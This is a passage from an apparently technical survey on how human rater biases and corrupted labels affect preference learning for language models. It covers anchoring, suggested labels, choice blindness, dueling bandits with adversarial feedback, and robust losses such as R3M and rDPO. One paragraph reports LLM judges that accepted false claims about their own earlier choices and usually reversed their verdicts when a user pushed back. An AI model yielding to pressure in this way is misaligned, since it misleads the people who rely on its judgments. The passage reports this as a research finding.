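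A suggested label does favor one answer. If s is 1 when the suggestion is answer a and −1 when it is answer b, a simple model is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + αs),

where α is the pull of the suggestion. Random suggestions reveal α in the same way that swapping the order reveals κ. If raters choose a 65% of the time when the screen suggests a and 50% of the time when it suggests b, the log-odds are 0.62 and 0, so α is 0.31. With 400 labels for each suggestion, the standard error is about 0.07, so an experiment of this kind would be fairly cheap.

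In practice, suggestions come from a model rather than being random. If the model always suggests the longer answer, raters who don't care about length will appear to prefer longer answers. No one could tell from the final labels whether this bias came from the suggestions or from the raters themselves.

Earlier pairs can matter too. A run of excellent answers may raise a rater's standard, but a higher standard applies to both answers in the next pair and cancels. A run of padded answers may instead make the rater less patient with length, which affects the next choice whenever the two answers differ in length. If m is the average length of the answers seen so far, the length bias might be

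(c + γm)(x(a) − x(b)),

where x is length and γ is the effect of the earlier answers. Showing the same pair after different earlier pairs would reveal γ, because m changes while the two answers stay the same. It would not reveal c, which remains mixed with quality. Shuffling the pairs separately for each rater stops the effect from attaching to particular pairs, but its average becomes part of the overall length bias.

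### Scores given one after another

A judge who scores figure skaters in turn doesn't know how good the later ones will be. Wang and Pananjady (2022) studied this problem in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, using circles of different sizes. Online workers saw one circle at a time, rated its size relative to the whole set on a ten-point scale, and could not go back. In one experiment, all 50 workers ended with the same five large circles. Workers who had started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99, while those who had started with the large ones gave them 6.78.

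In the model behind this work, an item's score depends on its position and its rank among the items seen so far. In the simplest version, item t gets the score r/(t + 1) plus random noise, where r is its rank so far, counting from the bottom, not a quality score. The first item always gets ½, apart from noise, because there is nothing to compare it with. The table shows the noiseless scores for five circles in one order.

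| Position | True rank (5 is largest) | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The last circle is larger than the first but gets a lower score. Caution at the start is still reasonable, because Wang and Pananjady prove that if every order is equally likely, r/(t + 1) minimizes the expected squared error in estimating an item's final standing. They also prove that with four or more items, at least one order produces such a reversal under any scoring rule that depends only on position and rank so far and always gives a higher rank a higher score at the same position.

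The correction recovers each item's rank among the items rated so far. Multiplying the scores in the table by t + 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, which correctly places the fifth circle second from the bottom. When scores are noisy, the analyst can round each product to the nearest whole number from 1 to t. Every such list of ranks describes exactly one final order, so rounding each product separately also gives the least-squares fit for the whole sequence. In simulations and on the crowdsourced data, the correction often gave a better ranking than the raw scores.

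The model assumes that raters remember earlier items well enough to rank the new one among them, and that they start without a scale in mind. The second assumption did not quite hold for the workers, who gave larger circles higher scores even when those circles came first. Wang and Pananjady therefore extend the model to include prior knowledge.

The noiseless model also puts neighboring items in the right order every time. Items further apart in the sequence are harder to compare, and another experiment suggests that these comparisons can also be biased. Fifty workers rated circles in the order shown in the table, then said from memory whether the first or the last was larger. Only 25 answered correctly, and 16 of those 25 had given scores that implied the opposite. Another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, and 47 of them answered correctly.

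Treating these answers as comparisons in both orders gives log-odds of 0 and 2.75 in favor of the first circle, which implies a κ of about 1.4. These workers had seen three larger circles in between, which may have made the last one seem small, and they may also have wanted their answers to match their scores. The circles would have been easy to tell apart on the same page. Keeping both responses on the screen should therefore protect preference labels from much of this effect, though perhaps less when the responses are too long to view together.

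### Checking a suggested label

Many annotation projects save time by having people check labels proposed by a model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle such proposals in a randomized experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure described as coming from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong.

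For half the workers, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. If first impressions had anchored the workers' judgments, the two groups should have treated the remaining seven suggestions differently, but they did not. Either the workers checked each table on its own merits, or their opinion of AI was too settled for three examples to change.

Workers rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took the extra effort of entering the right figure. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. Workers who had expressed more favorable attitudes to AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions.

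The kind of error also mattered. Workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that couldn't be spotted without understanding the reporting rules. If the same is true of language model answers, a suggested label will influence raters most when the answers are hardest for them to check.

The experiment cannot show how strongly suggestions influence people's judgments, because every worker saw suggestions. It also used questions with a right answer instead of comparisons. Still, the result about effort suggests that in preference labeling, raters who have to write a reason only when they disagree with the suggested answer may agree more often to avoid the work, which would increase α.

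### When raters don't notice a swapped choice

A person who can't remember which answer they chose may not have had a firm preference. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using choice blindness, a method psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, they saw the chosen answer again and explained why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

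The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. Workers who didn't report a swap had not necessarily adopted the other preference. Of the explanations for the 182 unreported swaps (91%), 42 drew on the substituted answer, 69 described the answer the worker had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to tell. LLMs classified the explanations, with manual checks.

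The swap came after the choice, so it did not change any label. The result shows that asking raters to explain a recorded choice is an unreliable way to catch recording errors. It does not show how often raters would choose differently if they saw the same pair again, or that an anchor had influenced them. Part of the result may come from the design, since the page showed one answer without the other.

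Wu ran a similar test on 15 LLM judges by telling them, in the same conversation, that they had preferred the other answer. Nine of them almost always corrected the false statement, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply gave its choice without reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter instead disagreed with the judge's choice and asked it to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time.

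### Corrupted labels on close pairs

Wu also simulated the effect of unreliable labels on reward models, using about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Wu trained two networks, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, after flipping a random share of the labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller network and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy on unchanged test pairs changed little, as expected with random flips. For the smaller network, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

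Which labels were wrong mattered more. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest, then counted how often the smaller network disagreed with the version trained on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Disagreement on test pairs |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The 30% with the largest gaps | 23% |
| The 30% with the smallest gaps | 40% |

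Wu connects this to the LLM judges, which were more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their initial preference was weak. But reversing every close pair changes many more labels than ordinary uncertainty would. A rater who cannot tell two answers apart picks each one half the time, so about half the labels stay the same. Reversing nearly all of them would take a strong bias in a consistent direction. The simulation therefore gives an idea of how much damage a strong shared bias could do on close pairs, but not of how much damage real raters do.

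The corrupted models also selected worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, took the one a reward model scored highest, and scored it again with the model trained on the original labels. Selecting from more answers raised this second score by 0.335 when the labels were intact, but by almost nothing when half of them were flipped. The corrupted model's own scores still kept rising. They had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length, even though the flipped labels contained no information about quality.

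### Inconsistent ratings of harm

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels do not reflect a preference, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

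They then calculated an inconsistency score for each rater by dividing the variance of the person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected if their ratings were grouped at random. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

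This score does not measure whether a rater would give the same prompt the same rating twice. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild from severe cases may look inconsistent. Selecting any subset of raters would also change some verdicts. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half was used, and for 11 when only the less consistent half was used. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

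The result is even harder to apply to comparisons. If the less consistent raters are more lenient about everything, their leniency cancels out when they choose between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters improves a reward model. Their cheapest suggestion, repeating 5% to 8% of items for each rater, would measure consistency directly and works equally well for comparisons.

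### An audit for strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test their hypothesis that raters under long strain prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They had run neither the audit nor its pilot study when they released the September 2026 version of their paper. They acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little direct evidence from people who rank answers.

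The pilot would test language models rather than raters. It would give three successive training stages of the same open model 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. Software would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. Many parts of the training could cause a difference between the stages, so finding one would not show that strained raters were responsible.

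Rater records would provide a more direct test. If the hypothesis is right, the same rater's preference for comforting answers should grow as they see more distressing material. Companies that collect preference data could check this by comparing how each rater labels similar pairs before and after seeing such material. Outside researchers rarely have both the rater identities and the records of what each rater saw that this comparison requires.

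### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues try to reduce cognitive biases without recording what happened in the session. They ask an LLM to estimate the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set a separate rationality parameter for that choice:

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how quickly β changes around that level. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for one with D = 0.9, so the reward model learns almost nothing from the second choice.

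Having a detector set β for each choice can reverse a learned preference, which a single β for all choices cannot do. Suppose that three labels favor a biased answer and one favors the correct answer. With β = 1 for every choice, the best-fitting gap is −1.1, in favor of the biased answer. Lowering every β to 0.5 changes the gap to −2.2, which still favors the biased answer. If the detector instead assigns 0.02 to the three biased choices, which nearly removes their influence, and 0.98 to the correct one, the gap becomes about +3.6.

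Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. The larger set had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. All the labels were simulated. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger set correctly. The table shows its accuracy on that set after fine-tuning.

| Biased labels for each correct label | β = 1 for every choice | β set by the detector |
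|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller set, which had only 21 test questions, the method reached 49% accuracy, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed values of β. The model trained on this set also did somewhat better than the original model on 100 anchoring questions from the larger set, with 44.3% accuracy compared with 37.7%.

The improvement comes from information that the labels do not contain. For the larger set, the researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to reverse the detector's output where it was usually wrong. After this correction, the detector picked out the more biased answer in 82% of validation pairs. The researchers also used validation data to choose k and θ. Compared with a fixed β, the method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector recognized more than 85% of the time,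 but by at most one point for the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time.

In these datasets, the question itself contains the trigger for the bias. The detector's input is the prompt, the two answers and the choice, so it can detect an irrelevant number in the prompt. The input doesn't include the previous pair, a label suggested on the screen or the rater's fatigue, so detecting their influence would require a record of the session.

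## Dueling bandits with biased answers

When people compare pairs from a fixed dataset, their early answers don't affect which pairs they see later. Other systems use each answer to choose the next pair. This requires fewer comparisons because the system soon stops showing options that lose, but a bias can also influence which options are shown again.

### Choosing pairs and counting regret

Yue and Joachims (2009) named the dueling bandits problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. In the standard bandit problem, a gambler has to find the best of several machines while paying for every pull. In the dueling version, a learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins.

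Regret measures how far the learner's choices fall short of always showing the best option. Each option shown adds the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half. If the best option beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, a round with B and C adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A round that shows the best option against itself adds nothing. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds T means the learner never stops making mistakes. If regret grows like √T, the average regret per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

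Yue and Joachims' algorithm keeps one candidate, tries a small random change to it, and moves a little in that direction if the changed version wins. They proved that its regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) if quality has a single peak and changes smoothly. They tested it on web search data with simulated users, whose choices depended on relevance labels. Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the version with a fixed list of K options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*.

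### Interleaving search results

Dueling bandits originally compared ranking functions for a search engine, using clicks as the answers. Clicks have a position bias because people tend to click higher results regardless of relevance. Joachims, Granka and colleagues studied this using eye tracking and human relevance judgments in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005). They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased", but that relative preferences derived from them are reasonably accurate on average.

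Interleaving turns clicks into a duel by merging two result lists into one. In the team-draft version, the lists take turns adding their highest-ranked page that isn't already included, and a coin toss decides which list goes first in each round. Suppose list A ranks pages p, q, r and s, and list B ranks q, t, p and u. If A goes first in the first round, A adds p and B adds q. If B goes first in the second, B adds t and A adds r, because q is already included. The user sees p, q, t, r without knowing which list supplied each page. If the user clicks q and t, B wins the duel by two clicks to none.

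The coin tosses cancel the position bias. If users click the first page of each round 30% of the time and the second 20% of the time, regardless of what the pages contain, each list's page has a 25% chance of being clicked in each round. A catchy title that attracts clicks in either position still helps the list that supplied it, so an item-level bias remains.

A merging rule can also create its own bias. Balanced interleaving uses a single coin toss, and the lists then alternate. In a simple version, a single click counts for the list that ranked the clicked page higher. Suppose A ranks four pages a, b, c, d and B ranks them b, c, d, a. B ranks three of the four pages higher, so it wins three times out of four when a user clicks at random. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* presents a bias-corrected version, which Amazon has used on billions of shoppers' queries. In ten online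 experiments, it was 60 times as sensitive as ordinary A/B tests, which show each list to a different group of users.

### A budget for distorted answers

Interleaving deals with one known bias. Theorists have also studied distortions of unknown form by imagining that an opponent, such as a seller who pays for fake clicks, reverses some of the answers. The opponent can reverse at most C answers in total, where C is called the corruption budget.

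If a learner permanently drops losing options, a few reversed answers early on can make it eliminate the best one. The algorithm in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) therefore keeps every option but rarely compares the weak ones. It works in periods of increasing length and estimates how weak each option is from the latest period only, so early distortions lose their influence.

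Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, found a simpler method with a better regret bound. They treat the two places in a duel as two players, each using an ordinary bandit algorithm to pick an option that beats the other's choice. Both papers assume that one option beats every other more than half the time. The table shows how regret grows, leaving out constants and minor terms. Δᵢ is the best option's probability of beating option i, minus one half, and Δₘᵢₙ is the smallest such gap.

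| Method | Options | Bound on regret | Is C needed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | K separate options | K²C/Δₘᵢₙ + Σ K²/Δᵢ² + Σ (log T)/Δᵢ | No |
| Saha and Gaillard | K separate options | C + Σ (log T)/Δᵢ + √K | No |

With ten options and a smallest gap of 0.1, the factor K²/Δₘᵢₙ in the first bound is 1,000. In the second bound, with its constants included, each unit of corruption adds 2. If all nine weaker options trail by 0.1, the second bound for a million rounds is about 6,100 without corruption. The largest possible regret is 100,000 (Saha and Gaillard count half of each round's sum), and the bound exceeds this once C passes about 47,000.

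In their experiments with corruption, Saha and Gaillard reversed 20% or 40% of simulated answers at random, so these experiments don't test a bias that favors particular options.

### Answers described by features

A language model can write far too many answers to treat each as a separate option. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, describe each answer by d features and assume that its quality is a weighted sum of them. Their opponent sees the chosen pair and the true answer before deciding whether to reverse it. They prove that regret grows no faster than

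(d√T + dC)/s,

up to logarithmic factors, where s is the smallest slope of the curve that turns quality gaps into choice probabilities. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better for every such curve.

The slope matters because a reversed label is most misleading when one answer is clearly better. For the Bradley–Terry curve, s is about 0.10 if gaps can reach 2 and about 0.018 if they can reach 4. A refined algorithm for this curve removes 1/s from the √T term but not from the C term, because the opponent can use its reversals on the pairs with the largest gaps.

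The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when the two answers differ in ways that are rare in its data, so a single false label can't move the estimate far. This protects against occasional reversals, but not against a consistent preference for longer answers. As comparisons between long and short answers accumulate, the estimated effect of length becomes more certain, and the algorithm gives new comparisons of this kind full weight.

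The weights also depend on C. If C is unknown, the developer has to set a tolerance for reversed labels. A tolerance of √T keeps regret growing at about the same rate as without an opponent, but in a million rounds it allows only 1,000 reversed labels, or 0.1%. If the reversals exceed the tolerance, the guarantee no longer rules out regret proportional to T. Di and colleagues mention language models as a motivation, but they tested the algorithm on synthetic data.

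### Errors that shrink over time

People may also become better judges of what they want as they use a system. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this by adding a distortion to the quality gap, as the bias term b does, so that in round t

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + cₜ), with |cₜ| ≤ constant × t^(ρ−1).

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the errors fade. Within this limit, the distortion can depend on the options and on everything that has happened so far. The errors must fade, unlike those of an opponent who can distort answers at any time, but Cheng and colleagues prove that in the worst case, regret still grows at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ.

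| ρ | Limit on the distortion in round 10,000, compared with round 1 | Growth of the lower bound when T rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 10% | 32 times |
| 1 | 100% | 100 times |

A simplified version of their proof shows why small errors cause such large losses. Suppose options are numbers a between −β and β, with quality θa − a²/2, and θ is either β or −β. The best option is at one end of the range, but the learner doesn't know which end. A distortion no larger than β² can hide the difference between the two cases. Averaged over both cases, the learner then can't do better than choosing the middle option, which loses β²/2 per round. The distortion in the last round is limited to T^(ρ−1). If β² equals this limit, the total loss over T rounds is at least T^ρ/2. With 10,000 rounds and ρ = 0.75, this is 500.

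This version assumes that the learner sees a noisy score for each option, and Cheng and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons. The lower bound grows at the same rate as earlier lower bounds for unrestricted corruption. Those earlier results concern different kinds of options, so Cheng and colleagues say only that the matching rate "hints" that fading errors are no easier to handle than unrestricted ones.

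The algorithm takes smaller steps when ρ is larger, and its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with 100,000 rounds and five-dimensional options, regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. When ρ is unknown, the developer has to choose the step size without it. One setting tolerates total distortion of up to about T^(3/4). Smaller steps tolerate more distortion but increase regret when the answers have none.

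### A bias that does not fade

A constant bias corresponds to ρ = 1, for which the lower bound is proportional to T. Agarwal and colleagues' own lower bound shows why. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 in 60% of duels. An opponent who changes a third of option 1's wins into losses reduces its share to 40%. The answers then look exactly as they would if option 2 were better by the same amount, so no learner can tell the two cases apart. The opponent reverses one answer in every five rounds, so a budget of 20,000 reversals lasts for 100,000 rounds.

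A group of raters with a constant bias of −0.81 in log-odds against option 1 can produce the same answers without any opponent, because the log-odds of 60% and 40% are 0.41 and −0.41. Unlike the opponent, the raters have no budget limit. In the model used by Saha and Gaillard, which counts distorted outcomes even for pairs that the learner doesn't show, C is then about 0.2T. Their bound includes 2C, or 0.4T, but regret in this example cannot exceed 0.1T, so the bound is correct but rules nothing out.

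If each option has its own fixed bias, the learner settles on the option that is best once the bias is added. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3 in log-odds, but raters add 0.6 to B's log-odds because it is longer. B then wins 57% of duels. The learner sees the same results as in a problem without corruption where B is the best option. Saha and Gaillard's bound for that case implies that over a million duels, A fills on average at most about 1.3% of the two million places in those duels.

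Measured by true quality, the efficient learner's regret is then at least 73,000, which is worse than the roughly 37,000 from picking both answers at random. As with a fixed dataset, no one can tell from the learner's record of wins that B's lead comes from length.

### An incumbent that always comes first

Choosing pairs adaptively can also turn a position effect into a lasting advantage for one option. Suppose a developer compares the current model, the incumbent, with new versions and always shows the incumbent's answer first. The incumbent is worse than a challenger by 0.3, and raters favor the first answer with κ = 0.5. The incumbent's chance of winning a duel is

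σ(−0.3 + 0.5) = σ(0.2) = 55%.

If the developer replaces the incumbent only when a challenger wins most of 1,000 duels, this challenger has less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding. With random order, the incumbent wins

½[σ(0.2) + σ(−0.8)] = ½(55% + 31%) = 43%

of duels, and the challenger almost always takes its place. With fixed order, a new version has to be better by more than 0.5 to win more than half of its duels. A developer who tries improvements of 0.3 and discards each one that loses would therefore almost never make progress.

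How much a position effect slows learning depends on the rule for replacing the incumbent. Yue and Joachims' algorithm also keeps an incumbent, but it moves after every duel that a challenger wins. If the incumbent always comes first, a challenger that is better by 0.3 wins 45% of the time, and one that is worse by 0.3 wins 31%. The algorithm tries both directions equally often, so it still moves towards better options. The win rates differ by 14 percentage points, compared with 15 without a position effect, so progress is only slightly slower.

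Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm also keeps an incumbent and replaces it as soon as a challenger has won more than half of their duels so far. If the two kept dueling, a challenger with a 45% win rate would have an 82% chance of being ahead at some point. After taking over, it would have the position advantage and win 69% of duels. Early luck could therefore decide which option stays. Assigning positions by coin toss before each duel removes the incumbent's advantage under any of these rules.

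### A bias that grows with exposure

The learner's choices can also change the bias. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, study hiring committees that prefer candidates similar to their members. Each new hire joins the committee, which strengthens the committee's preference for candidates like that hire. Their model uses scores instead of comparisons. An option's average score is its true value multiplied by a weight that rises with the share of times the committee has chosen that option.

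Suppose two groups have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and each group's average score is its true value multiplied by its share of past choices. If the committee has chosen the weaker group 80% of the time, the average scores are 0.12 for the stronger group and 0.32 for the weaker one, so the weaker group looks better. Choosing it again increases its lead. Faw and colleagues prove that a standard bandit algorithm, which picks the option with the highest plausible average, can have regret proportional to T here.

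Their remedy is to give all remaining options equal turns before dropping any. When each group gets half the choices, the two groups score 0.30 and 0.20, which is the right order. The committee doesn't need to know how strong its bias is. Someone who knew could divide each score by its weight, but this would multiply the noise variance by 400 for an option chosen 5% of the time.

Giving every option equal turns works because the bias depends on exposure in the same way for each one. It would not remove a constant preference for long answers. Raters who become used to a model's style could create a similar feedback loop in preference data, but Faw and colleagues tested their model of the bias only in simulations.

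### Late answers recorded as losses

*Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) uses "bias" to refer to missing answers, not to a leaning in human judgment. The learner records 1 if the first option wins and 0 if the second wins, but it also sees 0 until an answer arrives, so every late answer temporarily counts as a win for the second option. Online shops face a similar problem when they suggest another product to a customer who is viewing one. Until the customer clicks on the suggestion, the shop can't tell whether they have rejected it or are still deciding.

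If the first option wins 60% of duels and 70% of the answers have arrived, the observed win rate is 42%. Dividing by 0.7 restores the 60%. Yi and colleagues' first algorithm makes this correction for each past round, using the probability that the round's answer would have arrived by now. Their second algorithm needs only the average delay. They tested both on six synthetic and real-world datasets.

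The correction works because records of past delays can show how many answers are still missing.

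## Robust statistics and corrected losses

Developers often fine-tune on a finished dataset, so they cannot ask for new comparisons, and they rarely know which labels are wrong. Robust statistics limits how far a minority of bad labels can change the result. Corrected losses undo the average effect of label flips, which they assume are random. Both approaches work well against careless raters and isolated mistakes, but when most raters share a bias, these methods can discard the accurate labels or move the estimate further from the truth.

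### An unknown share of bad data

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber described data in which most observations follow the assumed distribution and a share ε can be anything. The analyst may know an upper limit on ε, but not which observations are bad. This ε is a share of a fixed dataset, unlike a bandit algorithm's corruption budget, which is a total of the distortion over all rounds.

A single extreme value can move an average any distance, but the median is much safer. If 10% of the observations are bad and the rest follow a normal distribution, the median moves by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Collecting more data does not reduce this limit if 10% of the data are still bad. No other estimator can bring the worst-case error to zero either, because two different true distributions can look identical once bad data are mixed in. Robust estimators therefore guarantee a small error, rather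 than zero error, when the share of bad data is small.

For preference labels, even that guarantee may not be enough to tell which answer is better. In the earlier pair, the better answer deserves 62% of the choices, but a shared bias reduces this to 43%. Someone allowed to change a fifth of the labels could cause the same drop by turning wins into losses. An analyst who sees 43% and allows for such changes can conclude only that the true share lies between 23% and 63%. That range contains the true share, but it also includes values on both sides of 50%.

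### Robust learning from a fixed dataset

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to RLHF on a fixed dataset. It assumes an attacker who inspects the data and then changes the labels, the recorded behavior or both in at most a share ε of the comparisons. The paper calls this Huber contamination, although it is harsher than Huber's original version, in which the bad observations arrive at random.

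The method first fits a reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. It sets aside the share ε of comparisons that the current reward explains worst, refits the reward to the rest, and repeats. A robust planning algorithm then searches for a good policy. If the data cover some kinds of behavior poorly, the method also keeps other rewards that fit almost as well and guards against the less favorable ones.

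Mandal and colleagues bound how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. The bound depends on the share of bad comparisons, ε, as well as the number of steps in a task, the number of features and how well the data cover them. If the compared behaviors differ in every direction of the feature space, the bound is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker coverage conditions, it grows like √ε or ε^(1/4). At the ε^(1/4) rate, cutting ε from 16% to 1% only halves the bound. These results assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that there is enough data to make sampling error negligible. Their only experiments are simulations in a grid world, and they leave language models to future work.

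Trimming can strengthen a shared bias. Suppose that, as in the pair above, raters choose the longer but worse answer 57% of the time on every pair in a dataset. If a single gap describes all the pairs, the best trimmed fit with ε = 0.2 removes only choices of the shorter answer, because those are the least likely under that fit. The longer answer then accounts for 72% of the remaining choices, and its learned lead grows from 0.30 to 0.93.

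### A separate shift for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but let each one have its own error. In their method, R3M, comparison i gets a shift δᵢ, and training minimizes the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|.

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with the shift added. The second part charges for each shift in proportion to its size, which keeps most shifts at exactly zero. For given scores, the best shift is

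δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r(winner) − r(loser)), 0).

With λ = 0.9, for example, a comparison gets a shift only if the model scores the recorded loser more than 2.2 above the winner. If the loser is ahead by 3, the shift is 0.8. In ordinary training, a label's pull on the scores grows as the model's scores contradict it more strongly, up to a limit of 1. The shift lowers this limit to λ. R3M therefore weakens the effect of suspect labels but never reverses it. It also works with DPO, where τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) replaces the score.

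Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to (s + m)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, m is the number of separate scores to estimate and n is the number of comparisons. The bound approaches zero only if the share of corrupted labels does too. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) object in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the share of wrong labels in real preference data does not shrink as the dataset grows. The proof also uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value every shift is zero, because a shift of δ improves the log-likelihood by less than the penalty of δ. The guarantee therefore also applies to the ordinary fit, and the evidence for using shifts comes from experiments.

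The first experiments used three simulated robots and labels computed from the true reward, with three kinds of error:

- errors mostly on close pairs
- reversed labels on the clearest pairs
- short-sighted raters who gave more weight to the end of each clip

R3M had a higher average return than ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, error type and error level, although results often varied widely between runs. One of the error types, short-sightedness, is a directional bias. When it was strongest, R3M raised one robot's return from 69% to 79% of the return from training on the true reward. R3M may have helped because short-sighted raters still judge many clips correctly.

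Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B on human preference labels and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the answers. Against the starting model, R3M won 64.1% of dialogues and 62.1% of summaries, while ordinary DPO won 59.9% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points. R3M gave shifts to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude agreed with the human label less often on those comparisons. R3M also did better than DPO after the researchers flipped some labels at random.

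### Why a shared length preference is not sparse

R3M assumes that most comparisons need no shift. A general preference for length breaks this assumption because it affects every pair whose answers differ in length. Suppose that raters add 0.8 to the log-odds of the longer answer in every pair. R3M would then need a shift of 0.8 or −0.8 in every comparison. With λ = 0.9, the penalty would average 0.72, which is more than the loss of 0.69 for a model that gives both answers equal probability.

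The reward model can produce the same choice probabilities by scoring longer answers 0.8 higher, and the penalty does not apply to scores, so R3M learns to treat length as quality. It will then tend to flag comparisons where a rater chose the shorter answer against the model's prediction, including some where the rater was right.

### Undoing random flips

Corrections for random flips do not try to find individual errors. They reverse the effect of flips described earlier, in which flipping a share ε of the labels turns a true share p into

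p_obs = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Solving for p gives

p = (p_obs − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If the true share is 62% and a fifth of the labels flip, the data show 57%, and the formula restores the 62%.

This correction is right for many careless raters. Someone who clicks at random reverses half of their labels, so if 40% of the labels come from such people, ε is 0.2. The same is true of people who always click the left answer, if the answers are shown in random order.

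Now apply the formula to the biased pair, where the truth is 62% and the data show 43%. With ε = 0.2,

(0.43 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.38.

The "corrected" share is 38%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 43%. Subtracting one half from both sides of the general formula shows why:

p − ½ = (p_obs − ½) / (1 − 2ε).

The correction multiplies the distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2ε), here 1.67, and never changes which answer leads. If a bias has put the worse answer ahead, the correction widens that answer's lead. With τ = 0.1, fine-tuning would then divide the better answer's odds by about 160 instead of 20. If the better answer is also the longer one, the same bias raises its share from 62% to 79%, and the correction raises it to 98%. The correction can help only if the bias has narrowed the better answer's lead without reversing it.

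*PORT* (2026) cites studies that estimate labeling error rates of 20% to 40% in commonly used preference datasets. Setting ε from such an estimate is safe only if the errors are random.

### Losses that use the flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the correction into training. Write L for the DPO loss on the recorded label and L′ for the loss on the reversed label. Their method, rDPO, minimizes

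[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

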